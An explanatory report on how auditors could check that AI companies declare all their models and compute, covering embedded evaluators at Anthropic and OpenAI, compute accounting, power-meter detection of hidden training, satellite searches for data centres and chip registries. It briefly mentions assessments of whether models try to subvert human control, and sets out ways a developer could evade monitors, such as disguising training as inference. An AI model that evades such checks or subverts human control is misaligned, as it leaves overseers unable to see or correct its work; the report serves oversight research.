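The auditor and the company first have to agree on what counts as a model. One training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints, and a list of them all would be useless. A workable rule is to list every large run once, plus any checkpoint that someone later used for purposes such as testing, further training or answering questions. The list should also include fine-tuned versions, since a little further training can remove a model's safeguards.

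Next, the auditor extracts the records, either with read-only access or by watching an engineer run the search, because a company that exports the records itself can filter them first. The auditor can use hashes to remove exact copies of a model, but fine-tuning changes the hash completely. To find related models, the auditor has to compare the weights or follow the logs, which usually record the checkpoint that a run started from.

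The auditor then checks whether each model found in the records appears in the declaration, and asks the company to explain any that doesn't. The date, size and compute used should match as well as the name, because a declared "research model 7" could be a small experiment or the company's best system.

Finally, the auditor has to test the records themselves. Job numbers usually run in sequence, so a gap may mean someone deleted an entry. The auditor can also ask an engineer to train a tiny model without telling whoever keeps the logs, then check whether the logs include it. The auditor can also check whether the logged jobs account for all the chip-hours the cluster could have supplied.

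This mostly involves matching databases, so a company could automate it and repeat it every week. It would need to repeat it often because the list goes out of date quickly.

### An invented example

Suppose a company declares 40 models and its auditor finds 46 in the five kinds of record. Only 38 models are on both lists, so eight models in the records were not declared and two declared models do not appear in the records. Comparing only the totals would suggest that six models were missing from the declaration.

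| Eight models without a match | Explanation | Should the company have declared them? |
|---|---|---|
| Four small experiments | They failed within hours and fall below the agreed size | No |
| Two versions fine-tuned for customers | The company thought that the original model's entry covered them | Yes |
| One version fine-tuned by a research team | The team never told the people who wrote the declaration | Yes |
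| One large model under a code name | 300 employees use it, and nobody has tested it for safety | Yes |

The declaration therefore left out four models, and most of the risk probably comes from one of them. The auditor would test that model first and ask who decided not to declare it. The other three omissions show no sign of bad faith.

The two declared models that the records missed matter as well, because they show that the records have holes. Perhaps the company bought one from another firm and trained the other before its logs began. With two imperfect lists, an auditor can estimate how many models are on neither. Among the models that had to be declared, 38 are on both lists, two are only in the declaration and four are only in the records. If the two lists miss models independently of each other, the number missing from both is about

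$$\frac{2\times4}{38}\approx0.2$$

Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The reassuring result here applies only to models left out by mistake. Someone who hides a model from the declaration will also try to keep it out of the logs, so both lists would miss it.

### How much today's auditors can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. At level 4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

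In January 2026 the paper put the best existing practice at level 1. It recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Audits at the lower levels cannot rule out deception, including a deliberately hidden model, so they could not guarantee a complete list. But an auditor would not need level 4 to find the research team's model in the invented example, because nobody was hiding it.

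The paper's many co-authors include staff of three nonprofit or independent testing groups, METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. By November, all three groups had agreements to work inside AI companies.

| Assessor | What its staff can see | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic can redact certain categories of information |
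| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; METR sets its priorities within that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, with related training and monitoring records | Four agreed questions about whether models try to subvert human control | The same, with an extra rule for what employees say |
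| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | The same, and no results on internal-only models |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI has also brought in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help its own researchers monitor and debug training.)

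### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Six people have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report.

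Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, carried out between August and October, gives some idea of what such terms mean in practice. Over 11 weeks, METR saw training compute figures and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

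According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

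METR saw some of the data needed to check whether Anthropic's list of models was complete, but it did not do that check. In its main finding, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, so the gap between the best internal model and the last audited one can grow faster.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The arrangements the company announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are considerably narrower.

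In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

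Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the access, describing it in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's.

The assessors have some protection against hidden interference. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls for six staff to spend four months at the company and lets them publicly explain the limits of their work. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.

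The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for finding an omitted model. If Transluce's staff found a dangerous model that OpenAI had not mentioned, they could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report, but they could not tell the public.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but a company could also use it to add a missing model to its declaration, and readers might never learn that the model had been left out.

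### Who checks that nothing is missing

None of these announced assignments includes checking that the company's list of models is complete. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which describes a separate agreement with a consulting firm, comes closest. It says that embedded evaluators can identify "blind spots" and verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator could take that to include searching for omitted models, but it doesn't instruct them to do so.

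The assessors at OpenAI would have trouble searching for omitted models because they work with models, runs and tests that the company helped to select. METR's staff at Anthropic could search more easily if the risk team's tools can access the job logs and checkpoint stores of every research group.

Both companies give reasons for limiting what outsiders can see or publish. Anthropic says that some information could help malicious people, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and Anthropic made the same point when it announced the Accenture agreement.

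Secrecy is a weak argument against letting a few vetted people visit the company's premises to compare job logs with a list of models, just as it is a weak argument against a register of large models. They would not need to read the code or copy any weights, and their public report could give only the number of models they found, the number the company had declared, and the number of undeclared models it could explain. A company also does not have to wait for standards before adding this task to an agreement it is already negotiating.

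## Accounting for computing power in known data centres

Job logs help an auditor find missing models only if they cover all the work that the company's chips did. The auditor can test this because a chip can do only so much work in a month. The declared jobs and the idle time should add up to the chips' total capacity. If they fall well short, either the records are poor or the chips did undeclared work. Researchers call this check compute accounting. It works much like the calculation of material unaccounted for in a nuclear plant, with chip-hours instead of kilograms. It covers only clusters that the auditor knows about.

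### Adding up the chip-hours

The auditor first counts the chips. China already does something similar nationwide. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators report their computing capacity every quarter, inspectors visit a random sample of at least a tenth of the machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. The government learns from this how much computing power each region has, but not what anyone uses it for.

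Next, the auditor works out how much the chips could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a cloud company could apply to each customer:

$$\text{FLOP}=\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times\text{active seconds}\times\text{number of chips}$$

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches, often around 40% in training. Leaving it out gives an upper limit, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls theoretical compute. (The alternative is empirical compute, which a cloud company measures by counting operations or by tracking how much data moves to and from the chips.)

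The company then declares its jobs, and the auditor compares them with the total. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s gives these figures for a 30-day month:

| | Millions of chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 100,000 chips for 720 hours | 72.0 |
| Large training runs | 31.0 |
| Answering users' requests | 22.0 |
| Smaller experiments and tests | 9.2 |
| Idle: spares, repairs and racks not yet in use | 5.5 |
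| Left over | 4.3 |

The auditor can check these figures by re-running parts of randomly chosen jobs. Idle time is easier to check because idle chips use much less electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 63 to 96 watts for an idle A100, an older Nvidia chip that can draw about 400 watts when busy.

The 4.3 million chip-hours left over are 6% of the total, equivalent to 6,000 chips running all month on work that appears in no log. The gap may be innocent, because when a large run crashes, engineers restart it from the last checkpoint, and the chips repeat some work that the log may count only once. Suppose this accounts for 3.1 million chip-hours. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training (the often-quoted 2 × 10¹⁵ is for less precise 8-bit arithmetic). At 40% utilisation, the remaining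 1.2 million chip-hours could therefore still supply about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the same gap every month would reach the threshold in six months, so the auditor has to keep a running total rather than dismiss each month's gap as small.

Even if the totals match, a declared job may have taken more chip-hours than it needed. Suppose the company says that it trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and that this took 8 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest working out how many chip-hours an efficient company would have needed:

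$$\text{chip-hours accounted for}=\frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour}\times\text{achievable utilisation}}$$

At 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training, the job would have needed only 5.6 million. The other 2.4 million might have gone to undeclared work, or the company's engineers might be less efficient than the auditor assumed. To avoid accusing honest companies, Baker and colleagues would base the estimate on the utilisation that companies can achieve in practice, and perhaps help them reach it.

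Chips also repeat some calculations on purpose, because this can be more efficient than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a company that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP although its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration could be true of the model and still omit a third of the chips' work. That report rated compute accounting as moderately feasible, with less than a year of preparation.

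### Sampling chips instead of jobs

This way of checking training goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its code, data and checkpoints. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, check that each fingerprint belongs to a declared run, and repeat short stretches of the run to see whether they get the same weights.

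This avoids the problem of the undeclared fuel in the shed. Inspectors draw their sample from the chips they have counted and not from the jobs the company has declared, so it can include chips that are doing undeclared work. If 6,000 of 100,000 chips are training a hidden model, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them is

$$1-0.94^{50}\approx95\%$$

But the company under inspection owns the chips and runs their software, so inspectors need some assurance that the fingerprints are genuine. Baker and colleagues warn that re-running has a weakness too, because a developer might be able to fake the record of a run that never took place. Much of the later work is about how an auditor could learn what a chip did without relying on its owner.

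### Security features, network taps and sensors

Baker and colleagues compare three technical ways to do this.

| Method | What the auditor learns | What the auditor has to trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code, data and model each chip used | The chip's designer, its manufacturer and its basic software | Some chips have parts of it, but hackers could probably break them |
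| Network taps | What data passed between servers, or in and out of the data centre | The taps, which both sides have to inspect | Designs exist; the strongest need new hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors for power or current | How much electricity the chips used, and in what pattern | The sensors and their seals, plus a separate check that the declared jobs ran | Researchers have tested them on a few chips |

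Security features would give the most detail. One of them, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could sign a certificate for every job. If the software worked as intended, the company could neither run a job without producing a certificate nor delete the certificate afterwards.

Such features have a poor security record, though. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in related Intel and AMD technology during 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

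Network taps are separate devices, so an auditor can add them to existing clusters. In a design from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), equipment at the edge of the data centre records a hash and timestamp for all data that enters or leaves. The auditor doesn't have to read the data. If the auditor later asks about some of the data, the company has to show that its declared jobs match the recorded hashes. Traffic that matches no declared job would be a reason to investigate.

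*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware on the chips' data links that could count all the operations that contributed to a result. Its weak point is data from outside the cluster, which may come from uncounted work. The proposal would allow small amounts in without explanation, but log them so that they could not build up over time.

Sensors can also be added to existing clusters, and the auditor can choose how many. A few ordinary electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, but they also measure the power used by cooling and everything else in the building. To measure each chip separately, engineers may have to alter the servers and install thousands of devices. Baker and colleagues expect all these external methods to leave substantial errors and recommend them mainly where a small undeclared share of compute would not be dangerous.

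### How much work a power meter can miss

Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy a chip uses per operation varies too much for a power meter to show how much work the chip did. This energy depends on the kind of arithmetic and even on the numbers that the chip multiplies. On an A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of about 25.

They then calculated the most undeclared work that a power record could fail to rule out. They assumed a perfect meter and that the declared work really ran. Energy sets one limit:

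$$\text{undeclared operations}\leq\frac{\text{energy the auditor cannot attribute}}{\text{least energy an undeclared operation needs}}$$

The chip's spare time sets the other limit. A chip that constantly runs its declared job at full speed has no time for anything else, whatever the meter shows. The smaller of the two limits applies.

The researchers express the upper limit on undeclared work as a share of the work the machine could have done in the same period. In the worst case it was 1.16, so an auditor using the meter could not rule out even a full machine's worth of undeclared work. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The limit is cautious, but a schedule that the researchers constructed still hid at least 0.41. The limit fell to 0.059 only under much tighter conditions, in which the auditor could, for example, re-run the declared work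 and observe the chip's operating conditions.

Power readings are much more useful alongside other checks than on their own. The exact numbers come from laboratory tests on A100s, using the chip's own energy counter, and results may differ on a real cluster with external meters.

### Recognising training from a chip's current

An auditor may also be able to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. Training includes a step that inference lacks, updating the model's weights, and this step is detectable in the chip's electricity use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models.

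The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the detector on each disguise after training the detector on the others. It caught the disguised training at least 99% of the time for three of them. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88% until the researchers added a rule aimed at that weakness, which raised the figure to at least 98%. These results are encouraging, but an auditor would not know in advance which disguise a company would use.

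*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of prohibited work. The software learns only what permitted work looks like, here idling and inference, and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a GPU, the same type of chip as the H100, and tested the method on undisguised training and on training disguised in five ways. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained prohibited training. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

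One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but for 100,000 chips the same rate would produce about 11,400 alarms an hour, far too many to investigate individually.

The true rate could be much lower or much higher, because the estimate depends on a single false alarm. If false alarms occur at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in about 350 hours to one in 1.6 hours. For 100,000 chips, that is between 290 and 63,000 false alarms an hour. A longer test with no false alarms would still leave the rate uncertain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which studies electricity meters outside data centres, calculates that 336 hours without a false alarm show only that the hourly rate is below about 0.9%. Across 100,000 sensors, that could still mean 900 false alarms an hour.

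The auditor could instead respond only when many chips raise an alarm at about the same time. At Kimpson's rate, about 190 of 100,000 chips would raise a false alarm in any given minute. A hidden training run on 6,000 chips should set off thousands of alarms, which would be easy to notice. This works if false alarms are independent, but a software update or a sudden change in what users ask for could cause them on thousands of chips at once. The grid study could not show that its false alarms were independent, and a test on one GPU can't show it for a cluster.

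Kimpson also found a more serious problem with the reference recording of permitted work that the software must learn from. An incomplete recording is easy to notice, because the monitor raises alarms on declared work. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's declared idle time. But if the operator trains a model while the auditor makes the recording, the software can learn to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training and raise no alarm on declared work, so the auditor sees the same results that an honest company would produce.

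The auditor therefore needs to control the recording, for example by making it on separate chips that the company cannot use for anything else. The auditor would probably have to make a new recording when the company introduced a very different model, because the software treats unfamiliar work as suspicious.

Monitoring a whole data centre with one meter would be simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for this but tests it on simulated power use, so it does not show how well the detector would work in a real data centre.

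### Publishing how a company divides its compute

Sensors can't show why a company ran a job. Training a model that detects misuse may look much like training a more powerful model, but a rule meant to slow AI progress would treat the two differently. To enforce such a rule, an auditor needs the company's records as well as physical measurements.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, wants companies to report regularly how they divide their compute and to let outside auditors check the reports. It calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any rule to slow AI development needs them, even one that doesn't mention compute. Without them, a company could obey the rule on the chips that auditors monitor and break it on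 the rest.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for its computing power by logging every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time, and user or owner. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started in turn. Such a log would be useful even to a company that wants to declare everything, because activity it has not authorised can take place on its own computers, as in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

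Staff and AI software then sort the jobs by purpose. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, while 7% is idle. Before calculating these shares, the company has to convert hours on different chips into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip provides more computing power than an hour on an old one.

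The company might publish the result every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample, weighted by compute, of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as not making models more capable. If the company had misclassified a project that used a tenth of this category's compute, whether by mistake or on purpose, the sample would include it with a probability of about 96%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the classification was wrong.

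Dean and Larsen admit that the two kinds of research are hard to separate clearly, and that executives could lie or employees could hide work from executives. They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel where false statements carry heavier penalties. Those penalties could make a chief executive want to check the figures before signing them.

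### What fits inside a 6% error

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company would have so much to gain by cheating. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even with that incentive. The error is how far the audited figures could still be from the truth, presumably as a share of the company's total compute, not the probability that a company gets away with cheating. The estimate comes from an analysis of possible attacks, not from a trial.

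For a company with 100,000 H100-class chips, 6% is 6,000 chips. If they ran for a year at 40% utilisation, they would provide

$$6{,}000\times10^{15}\times0.4\times3.15\times10^7\approx7.6\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is more than seven times the EU's threshold and about three-quarters of California's. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips could exceed both thresholds. An auditor could therefore find that the accounts balance to within 6% and still miss a large training run.

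A percentage error that seems acceptable at a small company could hide an enormous training run at a large one, just as the same percentage error can conceal more plutonium at a larger nuclear plant. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts Google's computing power in late 2025 at roughly 3 million H100 equivalents, 6% of which would be 180,000.

A 6% error causes less trouble for a rule that limits shares of compute, but it still matters. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that a company use no more than 15% of its compute to make models more capable. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. If the auditor's figure could be wrong by 6 percentage points, a company that appeared to use 15% might really use 21%, or two-fifths more than the rule allows. That is still far less than the 64% in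 the example, so the rule could slow the company down even if the company cheated.

Auditors can check individual jobs as well as the total. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are for capabilities research. This would help detect a large job with a false label. A random sample of chips would be more useful for finding a job that is missing from the log, because a run on 6,000 chips is hard to keep out of the sample even though it makes up only 6% of the total.

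### Allowing only inference

Some researchers favour a simpler rule under which certain data centres could run finished models but not train new ones. The auditor would then not have to judge the purpose of each training run, since any training would be a violation. Governments could also limit the connections between servers, because training on many servers usually requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while running a text model requires much less. An auditor could also re-run some requests on the declared model to check that its answers match those the data centre gave.

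Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* includes "only being used for inference and not training" among the claims that companies should be able to prove. Amodo has an interest in this work, since Amodo Design supplied the chip for Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, but the experiment's results support the idea that an outsider can often recognise training.

The trouble is that inference can be part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to produce the answers that the developer will score, which is inference and often takes most of the compute. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, limits on communication alone might therefore hardly slow training, because a developer could update the weights elsewhere. Its author named three stronger measures, any one of which would probably make training with current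 methods impractical:

- proof that the declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation
- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes
- re-running outputs precisely enough to leave almost no room for hidden data

At first the author called it "still an open question" whether anyone could introduce such measures quickly. In a later note in the same article, the author is more hopeful and expects prototypes of some of them within months. The author also thinks the measures could gain at least a year, but doesn't extend that estimate to a situation where powerful AI is already helping developers find new training methods.

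The 95% target shows how demanding this would be. It leaves room for less than 5% of unexplained computation, while Dean and Larsen hope for an error of about 6%, and Kimpson and colleagues could not get below 5.9% with power readings even in their most favourable case. (The percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but all three concern how much work could escape the accounts.)

A data centre can contribute to AI development even if it provably runs only inference. AI agents can write code and plan experiments without changing their own weights, and a developer can use a model's answers to train another model elsewhere. AI Frontiers therefore proposes that inspectors monitor how much compute a company uses for internal inference. A strict ban on training would also stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw.

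A reply in the discussion of *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests, as a compromise, verifying inference first and auditing models after training until training itself can be reliably verified. That seems reasonable for clusters that mainly serve customers, where the company has little need to train and the auditor can test the model in use. The auditor would still need to know how much of the output goes back to the company's own researchers.

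## Searching for data centres and chips that nobody declared

These checks cover only clusters that the auditor already knows about. A company could pass every one of them and still train an undeclared model in a building it never disclosed. How hard that building is to find depends largely on how big it has to be.

### How small a hidden data centre could be

About 100,000 H100s draw some 130 MW of electricity, including the servers that hold them. By the same ratio, 10,000 draw about 13 MW, roughly the average use of 10,000 American homes. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, those 10,000 chips could do

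$$10{,}000\times10^{15}\times0.4\times7.8\times10^6\approx3\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That total is above the EU's threshold but below California's, and far less than the leading companies use. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double it. The largest training run recorded by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing power behind AI, was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have probably done larger runs since without publishing the figures. The 10,000 chips would need about four years to match Grok 4, and 100,000 would need about five months.

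The electricity needed also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, gets 1.1 million H100e from 946 MW, or about 0.85 kW per H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100e. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e might need 8.5 MW with the newest American chips and 21 MW with Huawei's, so China would have to hide more electricity use if it relied on its own chips.

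### Looking for buildings

A data centre looks much like a warehouse from above, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together usually distinguish one built for AI. Cooling units with large fans stand on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building. An electrical substation is nearly always close by, though in China it may be under a roof.

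The search usually starts with documents, because nobody can examine every warehouse in a country. Epoch AI's staff read news reports, company announcements and building permits, and then look at satellite images of the places mentioned. When they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. To get a permit in the United States, a developer normally has to tell the local authorities how many diesel generators it will install and how powerful they are, because the generators pollute the air.

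The cooling equipment then gives an estimate of how much electricity the computers use, which Epoch AI calls IT power:

$$\text{IT power}=\frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit}\times\text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, the staff counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

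Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes much larger errors. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff first calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of AI chips, enough to hold the whole 10,000-chip cluster.

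Satellite images can help analysts judge whether a data centre in another country is running, as they did at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025, images showed coloured smudges on the first building's cooling fans. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces, and Epoch AI took the smudges as a sign that the building was running. In March 2026, another building had its cooling towers, but there was no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

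The images showed when each building started up and roughly how much power it could use. For the chips, Epoch AI relied partly on Chinese disclosures, including a report that about 76% of the racks in the area were occupied. A government hiding a site would not publish such information or hold a ceremony.

By early December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This share does not measure the chance of finding a hidden site. Many data centres are missing only because Epoch AI has not researched them yet, and companies had announced many of the sites it did find. Epoch AI warns that obscure sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute, and the 13 MW cluster is far below that size.

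Governments have better satellites and more analysts than nonprofits, but outsiders have little basis for judging how well even the public methods work. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

### Heat, electricity and equipment

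Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so infrared images can help show whether a site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this, but flying a drone over a site usually requires access to the country's airspace. Satellites can take infrared images without that access, though in less detail. With either method, a warm building could also be a factory.

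The electricity company will know about a 13 MW customer, even if it doesn't know what the customer does. A government searching its own territory can ask for a list of customers that size, remove the known factories and hospitals, and visit the rest. It can't demand the same list from another country. If the other government is running the secret project, it can also tell the electricity company not to disclose the customer.

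False leads are a serious problem for a search this broad. Suppose a country has 20,000 buildings with similar power use and one of them is a hidden data centre. If analysts wrongly flag only 1% of the others, they will have about 200 false leads to check. They can shorten the list by combining independent signs, such as steady demand at night, large coolers and a new substation. A site with its own gas turbines would not appear in the electricity company's records, but analysts could still look for its fuel supply and the heat from the turbines.

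Searchers can also trace spending and equipment sales. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $500 million for 13 MW. Roughly two-thirds of the cost is for servers and networks, and most of the rest is for the building, its power supply and its cooling. The firms that make large chillers, generators and transformers know where they delivered them. Inspectors in Iraq used this method when they asked machine makers what else they had sold to the country. The method works less well for ordinary cooling equipment than for centrifuge parts, because thousands of legitimate customers buy the same cooling products.

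### Following chips from the factory

A hidden data centre still needs AI chips, and very few companies can make them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most complex machines that TSMC uses.

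In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but they prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to relying on finding secret buildings. One reason is that the chip supply chain is narrow. They also expect hidden data centres to be hard to detect, and they point out that developers can increasingly train one model across many sites, so no single site has to be large. Chips are also closer than buildings to the activity that governments want to regulate.

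A chip registry could start at the factory gate. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number, and every later owner would report where it was and when they sold or scrapped it. The calculation resembles the one for missing uranium:

$$\text{missing chips}=\text{chips made}-\text{chips scrapped}-\text{chips located}$$

Inspectors could start checking such a registry immediately, if the data centres' owners let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removed any between visits. This would take a lot of work and access, but no new technology.

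A chip could also prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so

$$\text{distance}\leq\frac{300\ \text{km/ms}\times\text{reply time}}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. The auditor can narrow down the location by timing replies to several servers in different places. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer.

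The key is the method's weak point. Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere it was not, and that today's chips probably need better protection against tampering. A chip that is switched off cannot respond, so the registry would need a rule about how long a chip may go without responding before someone visits. The method also does not work on older chips without the feature, unless engineers add a second processor beside them. A registry would have to find most of those chips through reports and inspections.

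### How many chips there are to track

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI compute, of which about 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI. The other 4 million H100e were mostly chips in transit to a data centre or awaiting installation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were using less than that, about 3.5 million H100e by the medians in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A registry that recorded only working chips would therefore miss more compute than these three companies were using.

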